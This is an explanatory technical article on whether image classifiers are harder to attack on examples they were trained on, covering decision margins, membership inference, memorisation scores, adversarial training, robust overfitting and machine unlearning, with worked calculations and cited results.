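# Are examples a network was trained on harder to attack? Memorisation, data overlap and measured robustness

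## What is being compared: robustness, membership and memorisation

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters the input to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A network that labels a photograph correctly will often label it wrongly after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Researchers measure robustness by attacking a model on a set of images and counting how many it still labels correctly.

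That score may depend on where the images came from. Suppose two networks face the same attack on the same 1,000 images, and the first still gets 60% of them right while the second gets 50%. Suppose also that 300 of the images were in the first network's training data. If the first network got 250 of those right, it got only 350 of the other 700 right, which is 50%. Its whole lead would come from images it had trained on, and would probably vanish on new ones.

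Differences this large do occur. In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a large network on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, using a method meant to make it robust. Under attack, the network classified 99% of its training images correctly, but only about 24% of the test images. At these rates, if one in twenty images in an evaluation set came from the training data, the set would overstate the network's score by nearly four percentage points.

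### Robust accuracy and the margin

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed examples that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest perturbation the attack finds within a stated size limit, usually written $\epsilon$. For images, $\epsilon$ often caps the change to any single pixel value. Xu and colleagues used 8/255, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

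*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) defines the attack success rate as the fraction of initially correct inputs on which the attack succeeds, whereas robust accuracy is calculated over the full test set. Xu and colleagues' network had about 59% clean and 24% robust accuracy on test images, so the attack succeeded on 35 of every 59 images the network had classified correctly. That is a success rate of about 59%, compared with about 1% on training images.

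Robust accuracy depends on the $\epsilon$ someone chose. The margin does not. It is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer on an example, also called the distance to the decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, write it as

$$\Delta(x;\hat{k}) = \min_{r} \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x+r) \neq \hat{k}(x),$$

where $x$ is the image, $\hat{k}(x)$ is the label the model gives it, and $\|r\|_2$ is the ordinary length of the perturbation $r$. If the attacker's limit uses the same measure of length, an example counts towards robust accuracy when the model labels it correctly and its margin exceeds $\epsilon$. A misclassified image has a margin too, so a large margin doesn't make an answer right.

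For a linear classifier with two classes, the margin is easy to compute. The classifier predicts a class from the sign of $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, and the margin is $|f(x)|/\|w\|_2$, the straight-line distance to the boundary where $f(x)=0$. A deep network has a curved boundary, and *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing its exact margin is in general intractable. The DeepFool attack approximates the margin. It replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current point, takes the shortest step to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. The sum of the steps is the perturbation, and its length is the estimate. DeepFool is greedy, so it can end at a point on the boundary that is not the nearest one.

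Projected gradient descent, the usual attack for measuring robust accuracy, changes the input within a fixed limit. It takes small steps in a direction that raises the model's loss (the numerical penalty for a wrong answer), and whenever a step leaves the allowed region, it moves back to the closest allowed point. The attack succeeds if the model's predicted label changes.

An attack that flips a label with a perturbation of length 0.3 proves that the margin is at most 0.3. When an attack finds nothing, a stronger one might still find an adversarial example within the limit, as *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out. Measured robust accuracy and measured margins are therefore upper bounds on the true values, and can be well above them. A simpler one-step attack gave perturbations about five times as long as DeepFool's on the same networks. Croce and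 Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a set of four attacks on more than 50 published models. They got lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two, and for 13 models the reduction was more than 10%.

When training images are compared with other images, the bound may be looser for one group than for the other. Croce and Hein show that the usual loss has almost no gradient where a network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, so the attack has no direction to follow. Networks tend to be more confident on images they were trained on, so an attack could fail more often on those images even if their margins were no larger.

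### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss small on the training examples as they are. Adversarial training fits the model to versions of the examples that someone has perturbed to make it fail. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the objective as a minimum over a maximum:

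$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f(x+\delta), y; \theta\big)\Big].$$

Here $f$ is the network. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the perturbation $\delta$ in the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ that most raises the loss $L$ for an image $x$ with correct label $y$. The trainer solves the outer minimisation by choosing parameters that keep this worst-case loss small. In practice, each training step attacks a batch of images and then updates the network on the attacked versions.

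The expectation in this formula runs over the whole population $\mathcal{D}$ of possible images, which nobody has. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, write down the version that people can run, in which a sum over the $n$ training examples replaces the expectation:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(f(x_i+\delta), y_i; \theta).$$

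Every perturbation in this sum is applied to a training example. Adversarial training therefore optimises directly for correct predictions near those examples, and other images benefit only as far as the effect generalises. The standard training loss has no term for perturbed images, so there is no reason to assume that a result about training images under one method carries over to the other.

### Members and memorised examples

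An example is a member if a given model was trained on it, and a non-member otherwise. The membership gap is the robust accuracy (or mean margin) on members minus the same measure on comparable non-members.

Membership is a yes-or-no fact about one example and one model. It gives no indication of whether the model needed that example in order to get it right. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure this need with a memorisation score:

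$$\text{mem}(i) = P\big(h_{S}(x_i)=y_i\big) - P\big(h_{S\setminus i}(x_i)=y_i\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is example $i$ and $y_i$ is its label. The model $h_{S}$ is trained on the whole dataset $S$, and $h_{S\setminus i}$ is trained the same way on $S$ without example $i$. The probabilities reflect the randomness of training, such as the random starting weights. The score is the chance that a model labels the example correctly when trained with it, minus the chance when trained without it.

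Computing the score directly would mean removing each example in turn and retraining many times. For a dataset of 50,000 examples, Feldman and Zhang estimate that a reasonably precise answer would take millions of training runs. They instead trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training images, and 2,000 for the larger ImageNet collection. Each CIFAR-100 image is therefore in the training data of about 2,800 networks and absent from that of the other 1,200. The estimated score is the difference between how often the two groups label the image correctly. This method needs far fewer training runs because the same networks are used to score every image. The estimate only approximates the original definition, because it refers to training sets of 70% of the full size.

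Take two invented images from the class "bee". One is a clear photograph of a bee on a flower. Of the networks that trained on it, 2,772 out of 2,800 label it correctly, and so do 1,176 of the 1,200 that did not:

$$\frac{2772}{2800}-\frac{1176}{1200} = 0.99-0.98 = 0.01.$$

The other is a blurred bee, half hidden, that looks more like a beetle. Networks that trained on it get it right almost as often as the clear one, in 2,744 cases out of 2,800. Of those that did not, only 36 out of 1,200 do:

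$$\frac{2744}{2800}-\frac{36}{1200} = 0.98-0.03 = 0.95.$$

Each image was a member for 2,800 networks. Only the odd one was memorised in any interesting sense, because the other bees in the dataset were enough to teach the label of the clear one. (A near-duplicate elsewhere in the training data could have the same effect on an odd image.)

Feldman and Zhang found memorisation scores above 0.25 for 18,099 CIFAR-100 training images, more than a third of the training set. The images they show with scores near 0 are clearly typical of their class, while those near 1 are atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. The score therefore overlaps heavily with difficulty, where a hard example is one that models learn late, or label correctly only if they trained on it. In *DeMem*, Luo and Li (2024) report a rank correlation between memorisation scores and a network's loss on each image of 0.78 for non-members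 and 0.50 for members. The lower correlation for members makes sense if training reduces the loss on the images that would otherwise have a high one.

The score is defined without any attack, so it only partly constrains the membership gap. An image that a model gets wrong before the attack can't count as robust. For the odd bee, robust accuracy is therefore at most 3% among networks that never trained on it, but could be anywhere from 0 to 98% among networks that did. The score barely constrains the gap for the clear bee, because both groups of networks label it correctly before the attack, and training on it might or might not have moved the decision boundary further away.

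### Level and drop

"More robust" can mean that a model ends up with higher accuracy under attack, or that it loses less accuracy on the way there. The two can point in opposite directions, as in this invented case:

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Drop in points | Drop as share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 98% | 60% | 38 | 39% |
| Non-members | 70% | 45% | 25 | 36% |

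Members start with higher accuracy than non-members, and although their accuracy falls further under attack, it stays higher. Comparing accuracy under attack gives a membership gap of 15 points in members' favour, but comparing the drop in accuracy makes members look more fragile.

To make models with different clean accuracy comparable, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023) proposes the quantity in the last column, which is the drop from clean to adversarial accuracy divided by clean accuracy. This equals the attack success rate, as long as the attack never gets credit for an answer that was already wrong. But the ratio hides how accurate the model was on clean inputs. Laugros et al. (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, point out that an untrained model giving random answers would be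 equally accurate on clean and perturbed inputs, and so would be scored as completely robust. They compare such ratios only between models of similar clean accuracy.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, who delete or shuffle words in language tests, use a version that first subtracts the accuracy $c$ of guessing:

$$R = 100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{pert}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c},$$

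where $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{pert}}$ are the scores before and after the perturbation. With ten classes, and so $c$ = 10%, the members in the table retain 57% of their above-chance accuracy and the non-members 58%. The correction nearly closes the difference in drop and leaves the 15-point difference in level where it was.

It is safest to report clean accuracy next to every robustness figure, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The network that Xu and colleagues trained had a clean accuracy of 100% on training images and about 59% on test images. The accuracy gap between the two sets was 75 percentage points under attack, but it was already about 41 points without an attack.

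### What can pass for a membership gap

A difference between members and non-members can have causes other than membership. The members may be easier examples. If they are mostly clear photographs and the non-members are mostly odd ones, a model trained on neither set would also do better on the members. A crossover comparison, in which two models train on different parts of the data and each is attacked on both parts, can separate this explanation from membership. Another possible cause is distribution shift, where the non-members come from a different source than the training data, with different cameras or a different way of choosing pictures. The model may do worse on them for that reason alone.

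Chance is easy to underrate as an explanation for a difference in measured robustness. If two groups of 100 images each have a true robust accuracy of 50%, their measured accuracies will differ by ten percentage points or more in about one comparison in six. With 10,000 images in each group, even a three-point difference would be very unlikely.

Researchers have reached three different answers about what remains. The first is that training on an example makes it harder to attack, which the 99% and 24% measured by Xu and colleagues seem to support at first sight. The second is that training and test examples are about equally easy to attack, since Mickisch and colleagues found no significant difference between their margins in networks with standard training. The third, supported by Lee and colleagues' experiments, is that the difference lies in memorised hard examples. In adversarially trained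 networks, the hardest CIFAR-10 images reached up to 100% robust accuracy as members and 0% as non-members, while easy images kept a substantial share of their robust accuracy even as non-members.

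## The view that training on an example makes it harder to attack

The case for a membership gap starts from the fact that a network's loss on an example keeps falling after the network classifies it correctly, as the probability on the correct class rises from 90% to 99% and beyond. Training therefore keeps adjusting the parameters to raise that probability. If a more confident answer also lies further from the decision boundary, examples the network was trained on should end up with larger margins than comparable examples it wasn't trained on.

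For a linear classifier, confidence and margin carry the same information. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, show this for logistic regression, which turns the linear score into a probability for the positive class:

$$h(x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Undoing $\sigma$ recovers the score, so the confidence also fixes the distance to the boundary:

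$$\frac{w^\top x+b}{\|w\|_2} = \frac{\sigma^{-1}(h(x))}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad \sigma^{-1}(h)=\log\frac{h}{1-h}.$$

If $\|w\|_2$ is 10, a confidence of 90% corresponds to a distance of 0.22, 99% to 0.46 and 99.9% to 0.69. Within one model, ranking examples by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by distance.

The length of $w$ matters, though. Doubling both $w$ and $b$ raises the 90% to 98.8% and leaves the distance at 0.22, so growing confidence during training doesn't prove that the boundary has moved. Fitting an example does usually move it. Take $b=0$ and a positive example $x$ at distance $d$. One step of gradient descent on $x$ adds a small multiple $c$ of $x$ to $w$, which changes the distance by approximately

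$$\Delta d \approx \frac{c\,(\|x\|_2^2 - d^2)}{\|w\|_2}.$$

This is never negative, because $d$ can't exceed the length of $x$. For another positive example $x'$ at distance $d'$, the change is $c\,(x^\top x' - d\,d')/\|w\|_2$, which is large only if $x'$ points in a similar direction to $x$. The step therefore helps $x$, and helps other examples mainly to the extent that they resemble it. The multiple $c$ is larger when the model's confidence on $x$ is lower, so hard examples get larger updates.

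A deep network has no single $w$ that applies to every input. Choquette-Choo and colleagues still expect the relation to hold, because earlier work suggests that deep networks are approximately linear near the data.

### Guessing membership from the margin

If networks have larger margins on the examples they were trained on, someone who can measure margins should be able to tell which examples those were. Researchers call this membership inference and study it as a privacy threat. For example, someone who learns that a person's record was used to train a model of cancer patients also learns that the person had cancer.

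The attacker in Choquette-Choo and colleagues' experiments sees only the labels a model predicts. To estimate an image's distance from the decision boundary, the attacker runs HopSkipJump, an algorithm that starts from a misclassified point and moves along the boundary towards the image. If the final distance exceeds a threshold, the attacker guesses that the image was a member of the training set. The attacker sets the threshold using a model trained for this purpose, whose training images the attacker knows. Half of the test images are members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

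| Basis for the guess | CIFAR-100, 30,000 training images | MNIST digits, 1,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the label is right | 83.5% | 53.2% |
| Confidence | 88.1% | 55.7% |
| Margin | 88.0% | 57.8% |

Margins did as well as confidences on CIFAR-100 and slightly better on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. But most of the 88.0% doesn't come from margins in the usual sense. The attack assigns a distance of zero to any misclassified image, so it always does at least roughly as well as the rule in the top row, which calls every misclassified image a non-member. That rule is right with probability

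$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{train}}-\text{acc}_{\text{test}}}{2},$$

and 83.5% implies a difference of 67 points in clean accuracy. The measured distances removed a further 4.5 points of error out of the 16.5 that remained. Among images that the network classified correctly, then, the margin did say something about membership, but it left most of the doubtful cases undecided.

The membership signal remains when the confidences are hidden. A defence called MemGuard distorts the reported probabilities without changing any predicted label. On MNIST, it reduced the confidence-based attack to 50.0%, which is chance, while the margin-based attack stayed at 57.8%. Members and non-members therefore differed in where they sat relative to the decision boundary, as well as in the reported probabilities.

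The difference shrank under strong $\ell_2$ regularisation, which penalises large weights, and under differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can influence the finished model. Both results fit the idea that larger margins come from fitting individual examples. But both methods also made the networks underfit and lowered their test accuracy, so the difference in clean accuracy narrowed too.

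### How far apart the margins are

Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, report the distances themselves. They trained six small convolutional networks on each of four image collections, each with fewer images than the last. For CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, the training sets ranged from 3,000 images down to 100. They then used HopSkipJump to search for the shortest perturbation that would change the label.

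On the network trained on only 100 images, the mean perturbation was 1.0755 for members and 0.1102 for non-members, almost ten times smaller. This is the most striking figure in favour of a membership gap, but it needs correcting because Li and Zhang's algorithm, as printed, stops at once when an image is already misclassified and so gives it a perturbation of zero. Guessing membership from correctness alone scored 0.815 on this network, where chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1, which implies that clean accuracy was 63 points higher for members. If the network classified all its training images correctly, it classified about 37% of the others correctly, and the mean perturbation for those correctly classified non-members would be about 0.30, still less than a third of the mean for members.

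An attack can only give an upper bound on a margin, so Li and Zhang also calculated a lower bound, the certified radius. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image and counts how often the network gives the correct label. The larger the share of correct labels, the further the image can move before the most common label could change. This guarantee doesn't depend on how well an attack searches, but it covers only a classifier that outputs the most common label across noisy copies, not the original network. For the 100-image network, the average radius was 0.1814 for members and 0.0909 for non-members. Across all four collections, members had the larger average in 23 of 24 networks.

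The gap tends to grow as the training set shrinks. With 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the radii were 0.1392 for members and 0.1201 for non-members, a ratio of about 1.2 instead of 2. Choquette-Choo and colleagues likewise found that all their attacks weakened steadily as they added training data. A plausible reason is that, with a large training set, training on other examples of the same class has already moved the boundary away from most places where a new image might fall. The trend in the radii is rough, however, since members and non-members had nearly equal radii with 500 images, 0.1036 and 0.1032.

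This limits how widely the result applies. Experiments on membership inference have mostly used small training sets, on which networks overfit badly. Mickisch and colleagues found no significant difference in margins under standard training, which is easier to reconcile with Li and Zhang's result if the gap shrinks as the training set grows.

### The same gap in models that trained on neither group

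One of Li and Zhang's results looks awkward for the whole view. They also trained "shadow" models, meant to imitate the original networks, on up to 46,000 other CIFAR-10 images. These models trained on neither the members nor the non-members of the original networks, yet they showed much the same gap between the two groups:

| Images used to train the original network | Original: members | Original: non-members | Shadow: members | Shadow: non-members |
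|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1392 | 0.1201 | 0.1392 | 0.1301 |
| 2,000 | 0.1866 | 0.1447 | 0.1873 | 0.1516 |
| 1,500 | 0.1398 | 0.1170 | 0.1416 | 0.1463 |
| 1,000 | 0.1808 | 0.1190 | 0.1962 | 0.1452 |
| 500 | 0.1036 | 0.1032 | 0.1152 | 0.1046 |
| 100 | 0.1814 | 0.0909 | 0.1819 | 0.0846 |

(The figures are average certified radii, and "members" always means members of the original network.)

Li and Zhang conclude that membership information transfers from one model to the other. The shadow models learned from the original network's labels, right or wrong. In the last row, that network had been fitted to only 100 images. A model that copies its answers across 46,000 images will copy its decision boundary fairly closely, including the boundary's extra distance from those 100 images.

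The members may instead have happened to be easier images for any model. The gap is largest with 100 images, but this fits both explanations, since chance differences in difficulty are also largest in small groups.

The CIFAR-100 results favour transfer. There, the shadow models showed a gap in all six cases, with radii of 0.0177 and 0.0068 for a network trained on 5,000 images. The set sizes add up to the 50,000 images in the collection's official training set, so members and non-members came from the same source. If the split was random, two groups of up to 1,000 images are unlikely to differ that much in difficulty. Difficulty could still explain the smaller differences in the table. At 1,500 images, the shadow model even had a slightly larger radius for non-members.

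One could tell whether transfer or difficulty explains the gap by training a shadow model on the true labels. The gap would vanish if transfer explained it and remain if difficulty did. Li and Zhang trained such a model for another comparison, but they give certified radii only for the shadow models trained on the original network's labels.

### Adversarial training and robust overfitting

How stable a network becomes around its training images depends on how those images are varied during training. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained networks on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images together with copies shifted by a few pixels. Test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7%, and it became harder to guess from the margin whether an image had been in the training set. But it became easier to guess from whether the predicted label stayed the same when the image was shifted, so the networks had become especially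 stable under shifts of their own training images.

Adversarial training does the same with the attacker's perturbations, and it produces the largest recorded membership gaps. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, trained a large network on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 96% on the training images and 47% on the test images. A network with standard training scored 0% on both, though its margins on training and test images could still have differed below the 8/255 limit.

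Clean accuracy explains only a small part of the difference in robustness between training and test images. The adversarially trained network classified 99.99% of training images and 87.25% of test images correctly before the attack. Of these, it still classified 96% of the training images and 53% of the test images correctly under attack.

Song and colleagues also varied the perturbation limit, using the same limit in training and in the attack:

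| Limit | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 99.99% | 82.20% | 17.8 |
| 4/255 | 99.89% | 70.03% | 29.9 |
| 8/255 | 96.08% | 46.61% | 49.5 |

Robust accuracy on training images hardly falls as the task gets harder, while on test images it almost halves.

In a further experiment, they attacked only half of the training images during training. This helps separate the effect of being in the training set from the effect of being attacked during training. Robust accuracy was 75.85% over the whole training set and 43.23% on test images. Even if the network classified every image in the attacked half correctly under attack, its robust accuracy on the other half must have been at least 51.7%, more than eight points higher than on test images. But without an attack, the network classified all the training images correctly and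 only 87.78% of the test images. Of the test images it classified correctly without an attack, 49% were still classified correctly under attack, which is close to the 51.7% minimum for the unattacked half. The results are therefore compatible with only a small benefit from being in the training set and a very large one from being attacked during training.

None of this happens unless the network fits its training data. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, Song and colleagues tried a method that trains against a provable worst case instead of against attacks. The network reached only 75% clean accuracy on its training images, and its robust accuracy was nearly the same on training images (65.8%) as on test images (65.4%).

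Training and test images may differ in ways other than membership in the training set, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of membership. Song and colleagues came closer by removing ten CIFAR-10 training images, one from each class, and retraining. They did this six times, which gave them 60 images that one model had trained on and another had not. Removal changed the predictions for these images more in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones. The study used only 60 images and measured confidence on unperturbed images, not robust accuracy. But the same images were compared as members and non-members, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result.

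Part of the gap arises because robust accuracy on non-members falls during training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) reported that, at some point in adversarial training, robust accuracy starts to fall on test images while it continues to rise on training images. They called this robust overfitting. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025), a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy on test images peaked at 47.8% on the 108th of 200 passes through the data and fell to 42.5% by the end. That drop widened the gap without making any training image harder to attack. Rice and colleagues found that stopping training early avoids much of this decline.

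Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. These features help a network rule out the other eight classes, but they also raise the score of the wrong vehicle, which limits how far the training loss can fall. Late in training, the network relies less on them and more on features specific to one class and memorised details of the training images. A measure of how much the classes' features overlap fell from 25.6 at the best point to 9.0 at the end. This correlation, together with proofs for a much simpler model, makes the explanation plausible but does not establish it.

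Robust overfitting gets worse as the perturbation limit rises to 8/255, then becomes milder beyond that. Robust accuracy fell from its best point to the end of training by 5.3 percentage points at 8/255, 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. Wei and colleagues argue that under very strong attacks the network never learns many shared features, so it has fewer to lose. The milder decline doesn't indicate a better model, because the best robust accuracy at 16/255 was only 31.3%.

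### When robust training widens the gap

There are theoretical reasons to expect some gap in robustness between training images and new ones. Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that, even in simple settings, learning to be robust can require many more examples than learning to be accurate. A training set large enough for good clean accuracy on new images may therefore be far too small for good robust accuracy.

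More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a related result for predicting noisy numerical labels. Let $v$ be the part of the squared error that no model can avoid on new data, $\hat R$ the model's clean error on its training data, and $\rho$ the perturbation limit. If the model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of input, then

$$\text{robust test error} - \text{robust training error} \;\ge\; v - \big(\sqrt{\hat R} + L\rho\big)^2.$$

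With $v = 0.25$, $\hat R = 0.04$ and $L\rho = 0.1$, the gap is at least 0.16. A model's training error can fall below the noise level only if the model fits the noise. If the model is also smooth, its error stays low near each training example, but this doesn't lower its error on new examples. The bound weakens as $\rho$ grows, so it doesn't explain why the gap Song and colleagues found widened as the perturbation limit increased.

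Adversarial training doesn't always leave a stronger trace of the training data than standard training does. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, compares the two by the loss gap, which is the average loss on new examples minus the average loss on training examples, both without an attack. His theoretical case is a linear classifier with two classes. Each feature averages $+\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other, with standard deviation $s$. For a perturbation limit $\epsilon$ below $\mu$, robust training gives the larger loss gap whenever the number of training examples $n$ satisfies

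$$n > \frac{s^2}{2\mu\epsilon}\log\frac{\mu+\epsilon}{\mu-\epsilon}.$$

With $\mu = s = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the right-hand side is about 1.1, so two examples are enough. With ten examples, Hayes's formulas give a loss gap about 42 times as large under robust training as under standard training. At $\epsilon = 2\mu$, robust training instead gives the smaller gap for every $n$. However, a perturbation of that size can move an average example of one class onto the average of the other, and Hayes accepts that "adversarial example" is then a misnomer.

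His experiments on CIFAR-10 matter more here because they use the usual limit of 8/255. With 200 to 500 training images, membership was harder to infer from the adversarially trained networks than from the standard ones. As the training set grew, the loss gap fell under both methods but faster under standard training, so the adversarially trained networks ended up with the larger gap. Very small training sets can therefore produce large membership gaps under either method, but at the usual size of 50,000 images the gap occurs mainly under adversarial training.

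If more data narrow the gap between robust accuracy on the original training images and on new ones, artificially generated training images might narrow it too. Wei and colleagues note that such images tend to improve robustness but require considerable data and computation. Higher robust accuracy on new images wouldn't by itself show that the gap had narrowed, since accuracy on the training images could rise with it.

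### What remains after a model forgets

Another way to look for the effect of membership is to remove examples from a trained model. Machine unlearning methods try to cancel the influence of chosen training examples without retraining from scratch. The standard for success is a model retrained without those examples. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) asked whether unlearned and retrained models still make the same predictions on slightly perturbed versions of the forgotten images.

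For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, they drew perturbed versions $x'$ within a distance $\tau$ and calculated

$$r_\tau = \frac{P\big(m(x')=y\big)}{P\big(a(x')=y\big)},$$

where $m$ is the unlearned model and $a$ the retrained one. A ratio above 1 means that the unlearned model recognises the perturbed image more often, which Hsu and colleagues call residual knowledge. In their main test, the perturbations were 100 samples of random noise per image, so the ratio measures stability under typical small changes. An attacker looking for the worst change might get a different result.

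They removed half of one class from CIFAR-10, from a 100-class selection of ImageNet, and from a small set with 200 training images in each of five classes. The original networks, which had trained on the forgotten images, consistently had ratios above 1. The same images were in one network's training data and not in the other's, a control that Li and Zhang's comparison lacked. However, some of the excess was present before any noise was added. On CIFAR-10, the original network classified all the forgotten images correctly, while the retrained one misclassified 9.5%.

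The unlearning methods gave mixed results. Two that only continued training on the remaining images kept ratios about as high as the original network's, but they still classified every image to be forgotten correctly, so they had hardly forgotten anything. Two others forgot too much, misclassifying more than 60% of those images, and had ratios below 1. On the small set, a method based on a linear approximation of the network misclassified 7.0% of the images to be forgotten, close to the retrained network's 8.3%. Its ratio still stayed above 1 under noise, so training continued to have some effect on the regions around those images, even though the error rate on the unperturbed images suggested that the network had forgotten them.

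Hsu and colleagues reported residual knowledge in over 7% of forgotten CIFAR-10 images for perturbations of about 0.03. The effect therefore exists for some methods, but only in a minority of images. The design also confounds membership with the number of training examples in the class. If half the aeroplanes are removed, for example, the retrained network could be worse at recognising all aeroplanes, including ones that no network trained on. Its accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 test set did drop, from 94.8% to 93.3%. Calculating the same ratio on aeroplanes from the test set would show how much of the difference comes from having fewer aeroplanes in the training data.

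## The view that training and test examples are equally easy to attack

If training on an image pushes the decision boundary away from it, margins on training images should grow during training and end up larger than margins on test images. Mickisch and colleagues tested both predictions in networks with standard training and found that neither held.

One experiment trained small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and, after each pass through the data, used DeepFool to estimate the margins of 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images, all chosen at random. The average margin jumped after the first pass, then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later. Training and test images both followed this pattern, with no significant difference between them. Overfitting is an unlikely cause of the decline, because margins were already shrinking while test error was still falling.

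### Why margins can shrink as confidence grows

Mickisch and colleagues have no proven explanation for the decline, but the approximation behind DeepFool makes it less puzzling. Near an image $x$ with predicted class $k$, the distance to the boundary with another class $l$ is roughly

$$\frac{|f_k(x)-f_l(x)|}{\|\nabla f_k(x)-\nabla f_l(x)\|_2}.$$

The numerator is the predicted class's lead over the other class in the network's outputs. The denominator is how fast that lead changes as the image changes. Training increases the lead, but the margin shrinks if the denominator grows by a larger factor. For example, if the lead rises from 4 to 8 while the denominator rises from 10 to 40, the margin falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

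Standard training doesn't force a deep network to learn the boundary with the largest margin. In *Hold me tight!* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built an artificial dataset that a network could separate with either a single flat boundary, at most about 1 unit from the nearest points, or a series of parallel boundaries, each 5 units from the nearest points. The network learned the flat boundary and classified every test point correctly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suspect that training favours solutions in which all points of a class lie in one connected region.

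Photographs a network was trained on can also lie very close to its decision boundary. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) shows training images from networks that do well on new data beside the nearest boundary points found for them, and each image looks identical to its boundary point.

### How small a gap the comparison could miss

Mickisch and colleagues' result doesn't rule out a small gap between training and test images. With 1,000 images in each group, chance alone can easily produce a difference of nearly a tenth of the standard deviation of the individual margins, so a real gap smaller than that would usually go unnoticed. Mickisch and colleagues also describe the same pattern for CIFAR-10 but show results only for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, training and test error both ended up close to zero, so there was little overfitting to produce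 a gap.

Detecting a slight dependence on the training data can take far more than 1,000 images. Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, attacked a standard ImageNet network by shifting images by up to five pixels. They used the shifted images to calculate a second estimate of the network's error rate. This estimate should agree with the ordinary error rate, apart from chance, on images that had no influence on the network. On all 1.27 million training images, the two estimates disagreed, and the test rejected independence with 99.9994% confidence. On random subsets of the training images about as large as the ImageNet test set, and so much larger than 1,000, it detected no dependence. The test is conservative, however, and doesn't measure margins.

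### Correctness instead of membership

Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that most of the apparent difference between training and test images comes from the difference in clean accuracy. Suppose a network correctly classifies all of its training images but only 44% of its test images, and that every correctly classified image has a margin of 1 while misclassified images count as 0. The mean margin is then 1.0 for training images and 0.44 for test images, even though correctly classified images have the same margin in both sets.

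More generally, if $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the clean accuracies on members and non-members, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ the mean margins of the correctly classified images in each group, the measured gap is

$$a_1\mu_1 - a_0\mu_0 = (a_1-a_0)\,\mu_0 + a_1(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

The first term comes from clean accuracy, and only the second comes from a difference in margins among correct answers. In the example, the first term is 0.56 and the second is zero.

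Confidence behaves in much the same way. On CIFAR-100, an AlexNet (an early type of image network) gave the true label an average probability of 85% on training images and 41% on test images. Among correctly classified images, the averages were 90% and 85%.

Rezaei and Liu tested whether margins differ among correct answers by measuring distances for correctly classified images only. They then tried to guess from these distances whether each image had been in the training set, giving the attacker the true answer for up to 80% of the images to learn from. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

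| Images and network | Clean accuracy, training / test | Mean distance, training | Mean distance, test | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.7% / 99.1% | 1.372 | 1.371 | 49.86% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 99.4% / 93.9% | 51.3 | 50.3 | 51.05% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 100% / 95.5% | 51.4 | 50.2 | 50.14% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 92.5% / 43.9% | 53.6 | 54.3 | 50.45% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 100% / 82.8% | 52.8 | 53.3 | 49.74% |
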